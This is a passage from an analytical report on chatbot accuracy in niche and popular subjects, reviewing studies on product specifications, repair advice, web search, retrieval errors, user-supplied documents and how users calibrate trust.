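How much skill carries over depends on how closely the new subject resembles a familiar one. In *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025), examples in the prompt raised accuracy in Pyth, a language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%, but made almost no difference in languages that work on entirely different principles. Sharma and Chopra compare this paper with their own study, in which the successful agents had to build the connection to Python themselves and could test each attempt by running it.

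A private language such as Slang is in some ways an easier case, because its designers wanted people to be productive in it. An agent with a grammar guide and the ability to run programs could probably write a correct sorting function in Slang. But to price a trade, it would also need the names and inputs of functions that exist only inside the bank, which it couldn't work out from knowing Python.

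## Consumer hardware and other subjects compared

In programming, researchers could set the same task in a popular language and a rare one. Most subjects don't allow this comparison, because a question about an iPhone's battery has no equivalent about a river or a court case. This is one reason there is so little direct evidence for consumer hardware's reputation as a safe subject for chatbots. A few researchers have tested models on product specifications, buying advice and repairs, but they didn't measure how much training text covered the products, so their results can't show whether the amount of text improved the answers.

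### Specifications and buying advice

Gupta and Choudhary (2025), in *Fact Grounded Attention*, asked 1,107 questions about the specifications of 47 phones, 52 laptops and 38 electric cars. Without access to other sources, the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 correctly answered 4.1% of the phone questions, 7.6% of the laptop questions and 7.3% of the car questions. The same model scored 12.3% on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, and 31.8% on TriviaQA.

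The type of fact probably explains these low scores more than the subject does. Specifications are often exact numbers, and Li found that models recall the founding year of a well-known institution much less often than its name. Popular products also come in nearly identical versions. When asked about the basic iPhone 15, the model answered with the faster USB-C standard of the iPhone 15 Pro. More text about the Pro could make that mistake more likely.

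The scores are also weak evidence about current chatbots, because the largest open models have hundreds of times as many parameters as the model tested. Part of the answer key looks doubtful too. It lists 14 processor cores for the M3 Max chip, although Apple also sold a 16-core version, and seven seats for the Tesla Model Y Long Range, although most have five. Gupta and Choudhary were promoting a method that supplies facts from a database, and a low score without the database makes that method look better.

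Buying advice is harder to grade, because several products may suit the same person. Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026), in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, therefore checked whether recommended cars met requirements the buyer had stated. They used 149 Reddit requests from early 2019 that specified a transmission type or which wheels the engine should drive. Seven models answered each request three times, giving 3,129 answers. The researchers compared the recommended cars with government records and manufacturers' specifications.

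The researchers confirmed that 356 answers met the requirement and 34 broke it. They put the remaining 2,739 in a category for unresolved and other cases, often because the answer didn't identify the exact version of the car or the records didn't cover it. GPT-5 had 80 confirmed successes and Claude Opus had 44, and neither had any confirmed failures. Mistral-14B, a much smaller model, had 18 successes and 17 failures. In a similar check of 924 headphone recommendations, the researchers confirmed that 795 had the right type of connection and found none with the wrong type.

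This is mildly encouraging for the strongest models, but it covers only one or two basic properties of products that had been on sale for years, and it doesn't show whether the recommendations were good. The models' recommendations matched a product suggested by Reddit users in only 15–27% of cases, but Hallak and colleagues warn against counting the rest as errors, because the users may have favoured familiar brands.

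### Repairing phones and computers

*Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) is a fuller test of hardware advice. It uses 991 questions from Reddit about broken phones, broken computers and lost data. A technician with over ten years' experience in each area wrote the reference solutions and could consult the five most popular Reddit comments on each question. A different technician checked the solutions and revised 31 of them. The researchers also translated the questions into Bangla by hand.

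Six models answered every question in both languages. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each answer with the technician's solution and scored its correctness from 1 to 5, where 3 means partly accurate but missing important technical points. It also judged whether each answer was safe for a non-expert to follow. The averages below cover all six models and weight each type of fault equally.

| Area | Questions | Correctness, English | Correctness, Bangla | Safe answers, English | Safe answers, Bangla |
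|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 306 | 3.00 | 2.61 | 60% | 57% |
| Data recovery | 350 | 2.86 | 2.48 | 73% | 69% |
| Phones | 335 | 2.79 | 2.50 | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5.4 had the highest average correctness in all three areas, at 3.3 to 3.4 in English. Answers about phones scored lowest in English on both measures, although few products attract more writing. Rahman and colleagues didn't measure training text, but their searches of repair forums roughly indicate how much discussion each area had. They collected 64,514 rows on computers, 24,556 on phones and 14,575 on data recovery. Phones had more material than data recovery but slightly lower correctness in English.

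The researchers read GPT-5.4's poor answers and found different mistakes in each area. For failing drives, it sometimes suggested disk-repair software before telling the owner to copy the drive. Running that software first can destroy the data the owner wants back. Its phone answers often missed faults on the circuit board and sometimes described hazardous ways to handle a battery. Its computer answers tended to be long checklists that didn't put the most likely fix first.

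Another example was an iPhone 12 mini whose Face ID had stopped working after a battery replacement. The diagnosis depends partly on Apple's software and calibration procedures, which Apple doesn't fully publish. The web has a huge amount of text about iPhones but may have very little about this repair. The models' average correctness on Face ID questions was 2.77, almost the same as on phones generally, so unpublished information doesn't by itself explain the low phone score.

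The safety scores also depend on the kind of work. Opening a phone can damage its battery, so an answer about phone repair needs more warnings than one about a deleted file. In English, the share of safe phone answers ranged from 77% for GPT-5.4 to 13% for Claude 4.6. These models were presumably trained on much of the same public text, so the gap may come more from how readily each model adds warnings than from its knowledge of phones.

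### How far to trust the repair scores

A model can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but this one belongs to the same product line as GPT-5.4, which came first, and may have scored answers in a familiar style higher. The researchers didn't check its scores against human grades of the same answers. They also told the models to write one concise paragraph, while the technicians had written detailed solutions. Some answers may therefore have lost points for leaving out steps that the model could have given in a longer answer.

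The judge scored completeness separately, without seeing the technicians' solutions. In English, GPT-5.4 scored at least 4 out of 5 for completeness on every type of phone fault. Across all the answers, however, the rank correlation between completeness and correctness was only 0.17. An answer can evidently look thorough to a judge without the expert's solution and still miss the fault. Phone owners are in much the same position, as were the programmers who overlooked errors in ChatGPT's well-written answers.

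The lower scores in Bangla fit the idea that models learn more about repairs from English text, and in the experiments with invented facts, little knowledge passed between some pairs of languages. But the researchers didn't count repair text in either language, and the judge may also be worse at reading Bangla. The gap varied by model, and Qwen 3.6 scored almost the same overall in both languages.

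### Why much discussion need not help with diagnosis

Many pages can repeat a single fact such as a specification, but a diagnosis depends on the details of one broken device. The same symptom can have several causes, and people who post about it often leave out the details needed to tell those causes apart. Rahman and colleagues found that many Reddit threads contained conflicting suggestions, some of them misleading or unsafe.

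In an invented example, 60 of every 100 phones that won't charge have a dirty port or a bad cable, 30 have a worn battery and 10 have a failed charging chip. Most online advice would sensibly start with the port and the cable. If an owner has already cleaned the port, tried another cable and replaced the battery, the chip has probably failed, and the most common advice won't help. Training a model on a thousand more pages about cleaning ports would make it more likely to repeat that advice, but wouldn't help it diagnose the chip.

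Technicians also learn by handling devices and watching colleagues, and much of what they learn never reaches the web. Forum posts are less useful if nobody reports whether the suggested repair worked. A model trained on such posts learns what people usually suggest, which may differ from what fixes the device.

There are few discussions of faulty S5 controllers for a model to learn from, but a fault code in a manual may point directly to the cause. If a model has learned the code, it could diagnose the fault more easily than it could diagnose a phone that won't switch on.

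### Rivers, disasters and cars

Braslavski and colleagues compared a consumer product, cars, with rivers and natural disasters. Their RiDiC dataset contains 1,000 of each. They divided each subject into three tiers by English Wikipedia page views in 2024, with a third of the views in each tier. The popular tier includes the Yangtze and the Honda CR-V, while the long-tail tier includes the River Yare in England and the Moskvitch 402, a Soviet car.

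Three models wrote a passage about each item. A program split every passage into separate statements, typically 25 to 30, and a small language model checked each one against the item's Wikipedia page. The table gives the resulting precision in English for two of the models, GPT-5 (released in 2025) and Llama 3 (eight billion parameters).

| Model and subject | Popular | Middle | Long-tail |
|---|---|---|---|
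| GPT-5, disasters | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| GPT-5, cars | 77% | 72% | 63% |
| GPT-5, rivers | 74% | 63% | 50% |
| Llama 3, disasters | 72% | 70% | 43% |
| Llama 3, cars | 53% | 48% | 32% |
| Llama 3, rivers | 58% | 42% | 25% |

Within each subject, precision falls as the items become less popular, and it falls more for the smaller model. The third model, Qwen 2.5, shows the same pattern. These are correlations with page views, not with counts of training text.

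The models weren't always more precise about subjects with more page views. The average car page had about 47,000 views in 2024, compared with 17,000 for a disaster and 1,500 for a river. Yet all three models were more precise about popular disasters than about popular cars, and the two smaller models were also more precise about popular rivers. A car may have many engines, trim levels and model years that a model can confuse, while a hurricane has one path and one date. Wikidata, where the researchers got their items, treats six generations of the Honda CR-V as one item but gives each generation of the BMW 3 Series its own. The researchers didn't test whether this affected the scores.

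The tiers are also relative to each subject, so a long-tail car can have far more readers than an ordinary river. This may help explain why answers about cars are better than answers about rivers in the lowest tier.

Part of the drop between tiers may come from the checking, because Wikipedia pages about obscure items tend to be short and may leave out facts that the model got right. When the researchers added pages from a Wikipedia search, GPT-5's gap between popular and long-tail items shrank from 14 points to 8 for cars and from 24 to 13 for rivers. Some of the narrowing came from lower scores for popular items, which suggests that the extra pages sometimes confused the checker.

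In a simpler test that avoids that problem, the researchers compared the river lengths in the answers with those in Wikidata. Qwen 2.5's average error was 2.5% for popular rivers and 80% for long-tail ones, while GPT-5's rose only from 10% to 17%. Some of the apparent errors may come from mistakes in Wikidata, which gave the Chicago River's length as 1.6 miles, while Wikipedia gave it as 156.

Passages about less popular rivers and disasters also used a narrower vocabulary, as they would if a model were filling in a standard description instead of recalling particular events. The effect was almost absent for cars.

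### The same subjects in Chinese

GPT-5's overall precision on cars was 67% in English and 42% in Chinese. On disasters it was 66% and 40%, and on rivers 55% and 38%. The Chinese test used only items with a Chinese Wikipedia page, which were more popular on average, and this should have made the test easier.

However, the Chinese checker was stricter. When the researchers translated a set of English statements that people had already graded, the checker accepted 53.9% of them, while the people had accepted 61.7%. Chinese Wikipedia also has less information to check against. These problems could explain a good part of the difference between the languages, so we can't tell from the scores how much of it is due to a lack of Chinese training text.

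English page views can also misclassify subjects for Chinese readers. The correlation between English and Chinese page views was 0.62 for rivers and 0.60 for cars, but only 0.16 for disasters. People mostly read about disasters that affected places they know, so an earthquake that is obscure in English may be famous in Chinese. GPT-5's Chinese precision on disasters was 45% in the popular tier, 47% in the middle and 39% in the long tail, so the pattern was much weaker than in English. Llama 3's precision still fell steadily, from 48% to 27%, so English popularity had some predictive value.

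### Comparing parts of the world

At the level of continents, RiDiC gives little support to the common expectation that models know more about places that appear often in English text. GPT-5's English precision on rivers was 62% for the Americas, 56% for Asia, Australia and Oceania, 55% for Africa and 45% for Europe. Europe would probably not come last if the amount of English text about a continent decided the result.

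But the researchers didn't compare rivers of equal popularity across continents, and the European sample may have contained more minor ones. Africa came first for disasters, with 78%, but the dataset included only 18 African disasters. Continents are also too large to settle the question, because Europe includes both Britain and Moldova. The researchers used page views for individual items and didn't count the text about each region.

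The amount of training text may also affect answers about different parts of a single country. In September 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? put 40 common questions to six AI tools. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that the tools' answers often didn't account for differences in legal rules between the parts of the United Kingdom. Most British legal text probably describes the rules for England and Wales, so a tool could apply those rules to a Scottish case. Which? didn't test this explanation, and some of the tools had searched the web, so their answers may not have depended on training text alone.

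### Comparing professional fields

The AA-Omniscience test comes closer than most to a fair comparison of fields, because it uses one procedure to write all 6,000 questions. They cover six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics as a single field. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes how a program drew the questions from authoritative sources and removed the ambiguous ones. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place.

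The models had no search or other tools, and the instructions told them to answer only if they were confident. The main score rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones:

index = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

Partly correct answers and refusals count as zero. Only three of the 36 models tested in 2025 scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8, after answering 36% of the questions correctly and about 31% incorrectly. GPT-5 answered 39% correctly but about 49% incorrectly, so it scored roughly −10. Newer models have replaced all of these.

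The scores can't show which fields models answer most accurately, because Jackson and colleagues tested each question on existing models and used the results to keep the final set difficult. If models had been more accurate in law than in engineering, this selection could have removed more of the easy law questions and hidden the difference. The researchers also didn't measure how much training text each field had, and none of the six fields is consumer hardware.

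Comparing models within one field is fairer, because they all answer the same questions. The models ranked differently in different fields, and models from three companies held the top places across the six fields. If only the amount of public text on a field mattered, the best model in one field would usually be the best in the others too. The companies presumably use different private data, filters and post-training, though some differences in rank could be due to chance.

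### When plentiful text teaches a mistake

More text also makes a model more likely to repeat a mistake if most of the text contains it. Suppose that 60% of web pages on a subject give the same wrong answer, and a corpus contains a random sample of them. The chance that most of the sampled pages give the wrong answer is 75% with 11 pages and 98% with 101. These figures are invented, and real pages often copy from one another. Training on the larger sample gives the model a more reliable idea of what people write, including the mistake most of them make in this example.

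One of the Which? questions may be an example. All six tools suggested that passengers could get compensation for a delayed or cancelled flight only if the airline was at fault. Laughlin points out that an airline blaming extraordinary circumstances must prove them, and may still owe money if it could reasonably have prevented the disruption. The simpler version of the rule is easy to repeat in travel advice. Still, nobody counted how often each version appears online, and the six tools could have made similar errors for another reason.

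Marketing can create the same kind of majority. A manufacturer's description of a product may appear on hundreds of shop pages, while an independent laboratory publishes its results once, sometimes only for subscribers. In October 2024 the Australian consumer organisation CHOICE asked ChatGPT and Meta AI to recommend household products. *Can you trust AI to recommend products?* reports that ChatGPT praised the strong suction of a Samsung robot vacuum, which had scored 25% for removing pet hair in CHOICE's tests. ChatGPT also praised the crispiness of food from an air fryer that had cooked chips worse than nearly all the others tested.

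ChatGPT's explanation of its choices included manufacturers, social media and forums among its sources. This is weak evidence, because a model's account of which training text led to an answer is unreliable. But the answers do resemble sales copy, and facts that only a laboratory can establish appear less often in training text than slogans do.

Which? ran a similar test of the free version of ChatGPT, with three kinds of request in each of 20 product categories. Morgan's *AI told us to buy these 8 products* reports that Which? experts thought fewer than half of the searches they analysed returned a good set of recommendations. One recommended fitness tracker, described as having "reliable step tracking capabilities", had earned one star out of five for how accurately it measured distance. The examples show what can go wrong but not how often, because both organisations picked out the worst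 recommendations for their articles and both sell access to their own reviews.

### Much text is not the same as current text

ChatGPT also suggested the Google Pixel 4a phone. Google's guarantee of security updates for it had ended in August 2023, which made it a poor choice for a new buyer. Most people who write about a phone do so around its launch, when they compare it with its rivals and say whether they recommend it. Far fewer write about the end of its updates years later.

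Suppose a corpus has 950 pages that recommend an old phone and 50 later pages that advise against it. If a model's predictions followed these proportions, it would recommend the phone 95% of the time. Doubling both kinds of page wouldn't change that. To give the newer advice, the model would have to connect each recommendation with its date and give more weight to the later pages.

Information about popular consumer products goes out of date especially quickly because companies replace them so often. Thousands of pages describe the iPhone 17 as Apple's newest phone, and all of them will be wrong once a successor goes on sale. Prices change even faster. A chatbot may therefore be quite reliable on a popular phone's screen size, which stays the same, but unreliable on whether the phone is still worth buying.

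There is far less text about the S5 controller, but its specifications no longer change, so an accurate manual from the 1990s should still give the right memory limit for the processor it describes. A model that has learned that limit doesn't need newer text to answer correctly.

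## What web search and supplied documents change

A chatbot that searches the web doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. It can find a page saying that security updates for the Pixel 4a have ended, even if most of the training text about the phone recommends it. On a niche subject, it can find a fact that appeared once or never in its training text. But the fact must be somewhere the search can reach, and the chatbot must find it and use it correctly.

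### From the question to the answer

In retrieval, the chatbot turns the question into a search query, a search system ranks passages by how well they match the query, and the model reads the top few and writes an answer. Sparse coverage of a topic can cause problems at each of these steps.

If an engineer asks why a red light on an S5 is on, a good search query would include the processor's model number and the manual's name for the light. A model trained on little text about the S5 may leave out both.

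Search systems rank passages in two main ways. Keyword search looks for the query's words in each passage and gives rare words more weight, often using a formula called BM25. Meaning-based search uses a trained model to turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers, then picks the passages whose lists are most similar to the query's. It can match "won't start" with "fails to boot", but the model may represent rare names poorly. *RPDR* measured how often the top ten passages contained the answer to a PopQA question.

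| Search method | Long-tail subjects | Frequent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 62.6% | 53.8% |
| Contriever (meaning) | 52.3% | 80.0% |
| NV-Embed (meaning) | 55.0% | 89.9% |
| Contriever with extra training on obscure subjects | 74.5% | 81.3% |

Meaning-based search therefore also does worse on rare subjects, though extra training removed much of this weakness. The training helped particularly with names that differ only slightly, such as John X and John XIX. Keyword search doesn't always have the advantage on rare subjects, since on a second set of questions the keyword method BM25 was only about level with the best ready-made meaning-based systems.

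Specialist fields have many such names. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a question about AbISCO-300, an adjuvant (an ingredient that strengthens a vaccine's effect). The search returned passages about AbISCO-100 instead, and the model effectively declined to answer. Another model might have answered from those passages. In the same way, an engineer asking about one S5 processor could easily get the memory limit of another.

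### When searching made answers worse

*When Not to Trust Language Models*, the 2022 paper that introduced PopQA, showed that a language model can answer less accurately with a bad search result than with none. The researchers gave GPT-3 the Wikipedia paragraph that Contriever ranked highest for each question and compared its answers with those it gave without the paragraph.

| | Correct with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
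|---|---|---|
| Correct closed-book | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong closed-book | 17% | 49% |

Adding the paragraph raised GPT-3's overall accuracy from 34% to 41%, but it turned 10 right answers wrong for every 17 wrong answers it corrected. The paragraph contained the right answer for 88% of the questions GPT-3 newly got right and only 14% of those it newly got wrong. These figures imply that GPT-3 got about 84% of questions right when the paragraph contained the answer. When it didn't, GPT-3 got about 10% right, compared with about 22% of the same questions without the paragraph.

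Retrieval helped most with unpopular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-3 alone scored 19%, and a much smaller model with retrieval scored higher. GPT-3 often already knew the answers about popular subjects, so a poor retrieved paragraph could only make those answers worse. The researchers therefore set a popularity threshold for each type of question, such as birthplaces or film directors, and used retrieval only for subjects below it. The best version scored 46.5%, which was 5.3 percentage points more than any method that treated all questions alike.

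These scores are out of date, because GPT-3 is obsolete and current chatbots can read many pages and search again if the first results are poor. But irrelevant pages also misled a later model, GPT-4o, when it received the wrong documentation for common cloud functions.

### When the source has the answer

In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) tested small Qwen3 models on PopQA's long-tail questions using YAGO, a database of 109 million facts. In one version, they added to the model's input the facts that YAGO links directly to each question's subject. In another, called KARLA, they trained the model to request particular facts as it wrote, and a program inserted the results into the text.

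| Model | Closed-book | Facts about the subject in the input | KARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 16% | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 27% | 59% | 81% |

With KARLA, the smaller model did almost as well as one 13 times its size, so size matters much less when a model can look facts up. But even with the facts in its input, the larger model got 41% of the questions wrong.

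The test was also easier than ordinary web search because YAGO draws mainly on Wikidata, the source of PopQA's questions, and the researchers replaced ambiguous names with Wikipedia page titles. An engineer looking up an S5 fault code may not find a database with an entry for it.

Search also seems to narrow the differences between leading models. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on one set of questions closed-book and on a different set with a search tool. Scores ranged from 16% to 76% closed-book and from 60% to 84% with search. Because the questions differ, the higher scores don't measure the benefit of search, but the smaller spread suggests that what a model has memorised matters less when it can search.

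### Six chatbots and the day's news

Same-day news is a good test of search, because no model can have learned it in training. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots that could search the web over 14 days in February 2026. Each day they turned new reports from six regional BBC services into 150 multiple-choice questions with five options each, 2,100 in all.

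Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69.0%. With search turned off, the chatbots lost 31 to 46 percentage points on the questions about the United States and Canada. They still got 51–61% right, far above the 20% expected from random guessing, presumably because they knew the background to many stories.

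The answer options made the questions easier. In a one-day check, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 70% when the chatbots had to answer in their own words.

Suzgun and colleagues also sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause.

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Found too little relevant material, or none | 38.8% |
| Found a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| Gave an answer in a form that the program couldn't score | 9.2% |
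| Replaced the source's information with the model's own reasoning or beliefs | 8.2% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organisation | 4.5% |
| Misread the correct source | 3.3% |
| Confused dates or dropped a qualification | 3.3% |

By this count, about 72% of the errors came from finding sources and about 19% from using them. This division is rough, because the three language models that assigned the causes all agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. The chatbot also writes the query and chooses among the results, so a better search engine alone wouldn't prevent all of the 72%. A careful reader might have avoided some of those errors by noticing that a related source didn't quite answer the question.

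Accuracy was 79.3% for Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% for the other five services, and every chatbot did worst in Hindi. Excluding GPT-4o mini, the error rate was about 16% in Hindi and 5–8% elsewhere, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026). One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but a chatbot answered 10% after finding an English-language shipping site that gave 10–12%. Chatbots answering Hindi questions cited English Wikipedia more than any other site, including Hindi news outlets, though it made up only 3.1% of citations.

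With search turned off, the chatbots got about 60% of the Hindi questions right, no worse than their score on the North American ones. The gap appeared when they searched, so their ability to read Hindi probably isn't the main problem. Part of the gap may come from the BBC's Hindi service covering more local stories, which the chatbots found harder in every language. The researchers also sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have brought up more English pages.

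### Questions that contain a mistake

Suzgun and colleagues also tested four chatbots on questions in which they had changed one detail to create a false premise. For example, an article about an avalanche described the nine people who died, and the altered question asked who was in the group of six survivors. This test added "Insufficient information to answer" as an answer option. The chatbots had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions from the same days.

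| Chatbot | Correct on false-premise questions | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

Noticing the mistake in a question and answering correctly were evidently different skills. Grok 4 often found the right facts without pointing out the error, while Claude often spotted the error and still chose a wrong option. The researchers wrote these questions to mislead, and used only 100 per chatbot, so the scores don't show how often chatbots answer ordinary questions incorrectly. People probably include more such mistakes in their questions about subjects they don't know well. An engineer might ask what a flashing light means on a processor whose light never flashes, and a search for that phrase could bring up another controller's manual.

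### What the web can't supply

With search, a chatbot relies less on its training corpus and more on the web. If the only page about an S5 fault is a mistaken forum post, the search will return that post, with no other page to contradict it.

A data void is a topic on which reliable sources are so scarce that poor ones dominate the search results. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, looked for the effect of data voids in 416 answers from four chatbots. They used 13 prompts based on false claims from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning or alongside conflicting reports. Almost all the citations came from prompts about narrow claims that mainstream outlets hadn't covered, rather than widely debunked ones.

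This fits the idea of a data void, but the narrow prompts also closely matched particular Pravda stories, which would have made those stories easy to find anyway. The sample was also small, and nearly all the citations came from one chatbot, Copilot.

Copying can make one weak source look like several. Lawfare describes how a false story can spread through fringe sites until AI systems that summarise the web repeat it. The same could happen without intent to deceive, for example if a dozen sellers of used S5 parts copied one incorrect specification. A chatbot that checked three of their pages would find that they agreed.

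A public web search can't find private or unwritten knowledge. Goldman Sachs could give a chatbot its own documents about Slang, but if a retiring technician never wrote down what they know about one factory's controllers, someone would have to interview them first.

### Documents the user supplies

When a user supplies a document, the chatbot no longer has to choose a reliable source. If a collection is too large to fit in the model's input, the software still has to search it for passages to use. The mix-up over AbISCO happened in a private collection of this kind.

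*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models everything they needed in the input, so they didn't have to search. Experts wrote 1,899 tasks based on 500 sets of material, including product manuals, technical standards and the laws of invented countries. They invented or altered some of the content and took the rest from new or niche sources, so that models couldn't rely on their training. Without the documents, one model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

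With the documents, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. But an answer failed if it missed any of a task's roughly 17 requirements, so a model that met each requirement 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 24% of tasks.

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements. In about three quarters of the tasks it failed by a single requirement, it had missed a rule about how to answer or what to check, rather than a fact. For example, a document might say that a report must include a particular warning if an event number is missing from a log. A model could find the missing number and still leave out the warning.

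The user's request usually gives no hint of such rules, which may be scattered through the document, so a search for passages about the request can easily miss them. This probably explains why none of the 12 methods the researchers tried, including several kinds of retrieval, raised the share of solved tasks by more than one percentage point. The share did rise, from 22.6% to 28.1%, when the researchers had GPT-5.1 list the document's rules before answering and then check its draft against them.

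The kind of document also matters. On CL-bench, models were much better at applying explicit legal rules than at giving legal advice on a complicated situation, and they did worse as the input grew longer. Chatbots should therefore be better at looking up an S5 fault code in a table than at diagnosing a fault from a long manual and a description of the symptoms.

Newer models may be better at this kind of work. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tests whether models can reason about and modify laboratory procedures. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available credit, and the other models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. This test gives partial credit, so its scores aren't comparable with the share of tasks solved in CL-bench.

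### What a model still needs to know

A specialist document leaves out what its intended readers already know. A manual for the S5 controller may tell an engineer to check an input module without explaining what one is or how to test it safely. A model can often fill such gaps from training text about other controllers, so the amount of training text still matters, but text about the wider field matters more than text about the S5 itself.

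Crespin and colleagues tested KARLA without the short descriptions it normally gives the model along with the name of each person or thing. Accuracy on PopQA's long-tail questions fell by 13 to 23 points, although the database still held the same answers. The model needs some information about what a thing is to choose which facts to look up. Population is a sensible fact to request for Paris, but if "9-hydroxyrisperidone" was absent from the training text, the name alone isn't enough for the model to choose relevant facts.

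*HIRAG* (2025) reports that its method for training models to use retrieved documents works very well when the documents contain the exact answer, but less well when they only provide supporting information. The paper also notes that training on general knowledge isn't enough for good results in specialised fields.

Prior knowledge can also make a model less likely to use the facts it is given. In another experiment, Crespin and colleagues replaced the facts about 400 subjects in the database with those of similar subjects, so that Paris might get London's population. When they put the altered facts into the input of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it used them for 89% of questions about the least popular quarter of subjects and 78% of those about the most popular quarter. A model may therefore follow a product manual more faithfully when it learned little about the product in training.

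Users often can't tell whether a wrong answer came from a failed search or from the model misreading what the search found. For *RAGTrace* (2025), researchers interviewed seven specialists, who struggled to tell the two apart. Six had no clear understanding of how retrieval worked. *TriageRAG* (2026) automatically sorts questions by asking a model each one with and without retrieved passages. There are four groups: questions the model already knows, questions it can answer from the passages, questions where it fails to use the passages properly, and questions where the search missed the evidence. It then trains the model differently for each group. *TriageRAG* also reports that a model trained only on passages containing the evidence learned to trust bad search results too much.

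## How far to rely on a chatbot in a niche subject

People mostly judge a chatbot by the answers they can check, which tend to be about subjects they know well or subjects covered so widely that a quick search is enough. If those answers are good, people may expect equally good answers on subjects where they couldn't spot a mistake. But many of those subjects have little training text, so the answers people check aren't a fair sample of the answers they rely on.

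In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most users said they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially if they knew the subject. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had come across hallucinations, and another 14% weren't sure. More than half of those who had come across them recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content. A well-written answer that gives the wrong meaning for an S5 fault code doesn't have that warning sign.

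### What an average hides

Suppose a chatbot answers 95% of common questions and 60% of niche questions correctly, and its users ask nine common questions for every niche one. (The figures are invented.)

| Questions | Number | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90 | 85.5 | 4.5 |
| Niche | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 91.5 | 8.5 |

The average of 91.5% is accurate for this mix of questions, but an engineer who asks only niche questions gets wrong answers 40% of the time, almost five times as often as the average suggests. Testing the chatbot on familiar subjects may not reveal the problem, since ten common answers have a 60% chance of all being right. If a repair depends on three niche answers, each independently 60% likely to be right, all three will be right only 22% of the time.

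Ranking chatbots by average score can also put the wrong one first. A competitor that scores 97% on common questions and 45% on niche ones would average 91.8% and rank higher, but would be much worse for the engineer. Badhe and colleagues note that public rankings rarely report separate scores for rare cases. Their example is a medical imaging system whose high overall accuracy could hide a consistent failure to detect a rare, aggressive cancer.

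Whether to act on an unchecked answer also depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. If a right answer saves the engineer one hour, acting on answers that are 60% accurate saves time on average only if a wrong one wastes less than 1.5 hours (0.60 / 0.40). At 95% accuracy, the limit is 19 hours.

### How people extend their trust

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise from one answer. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic.

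For most randomly paired questions, people didn't change their estimate, so they evidently don't treat every right answer as proof of general ability. The risk of misplaced trust is greater when two questions look related. For example, people who saw Llama 2 solve an economics problem became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it got wrong. A right answer about the S7 controller could similarly raise an engineer's trust in answers about the S5.

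Vafa and colleagues then trained a small model to predict these changes and compared the predicted expectations with the answers of eight language models. When right and wrong answers had equal weight, the expectations matched GPT-4's answers best. When mistakes were weighted so heavily that a user should rely on a model only if more than 99% sure, the expectations matched GPT-4's answers worst. However, the scores at that threshold ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and all eight models are now old. The result is weak evidence that more capable models mislead people more, but it shows that greater ability doesn't automatically make a model's mistakes easier to predict.

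People also carry a general impression of a chatbot from one task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated assistant for three tasks in random order. It was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Each extra 10 points in people's rating of its accuracy at the end of one task went with about 3 extra points at the start of the next.

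During each task, participants saw the correct answer after every question. They revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. If someone starts out 90% confident in the assistant, and that confidence carries as much weight as ten earlier observations, one wrong answer should lower it by 0.90 / 11, or about 8 percentage points. Someone who revised half as far would lower it by about 4.

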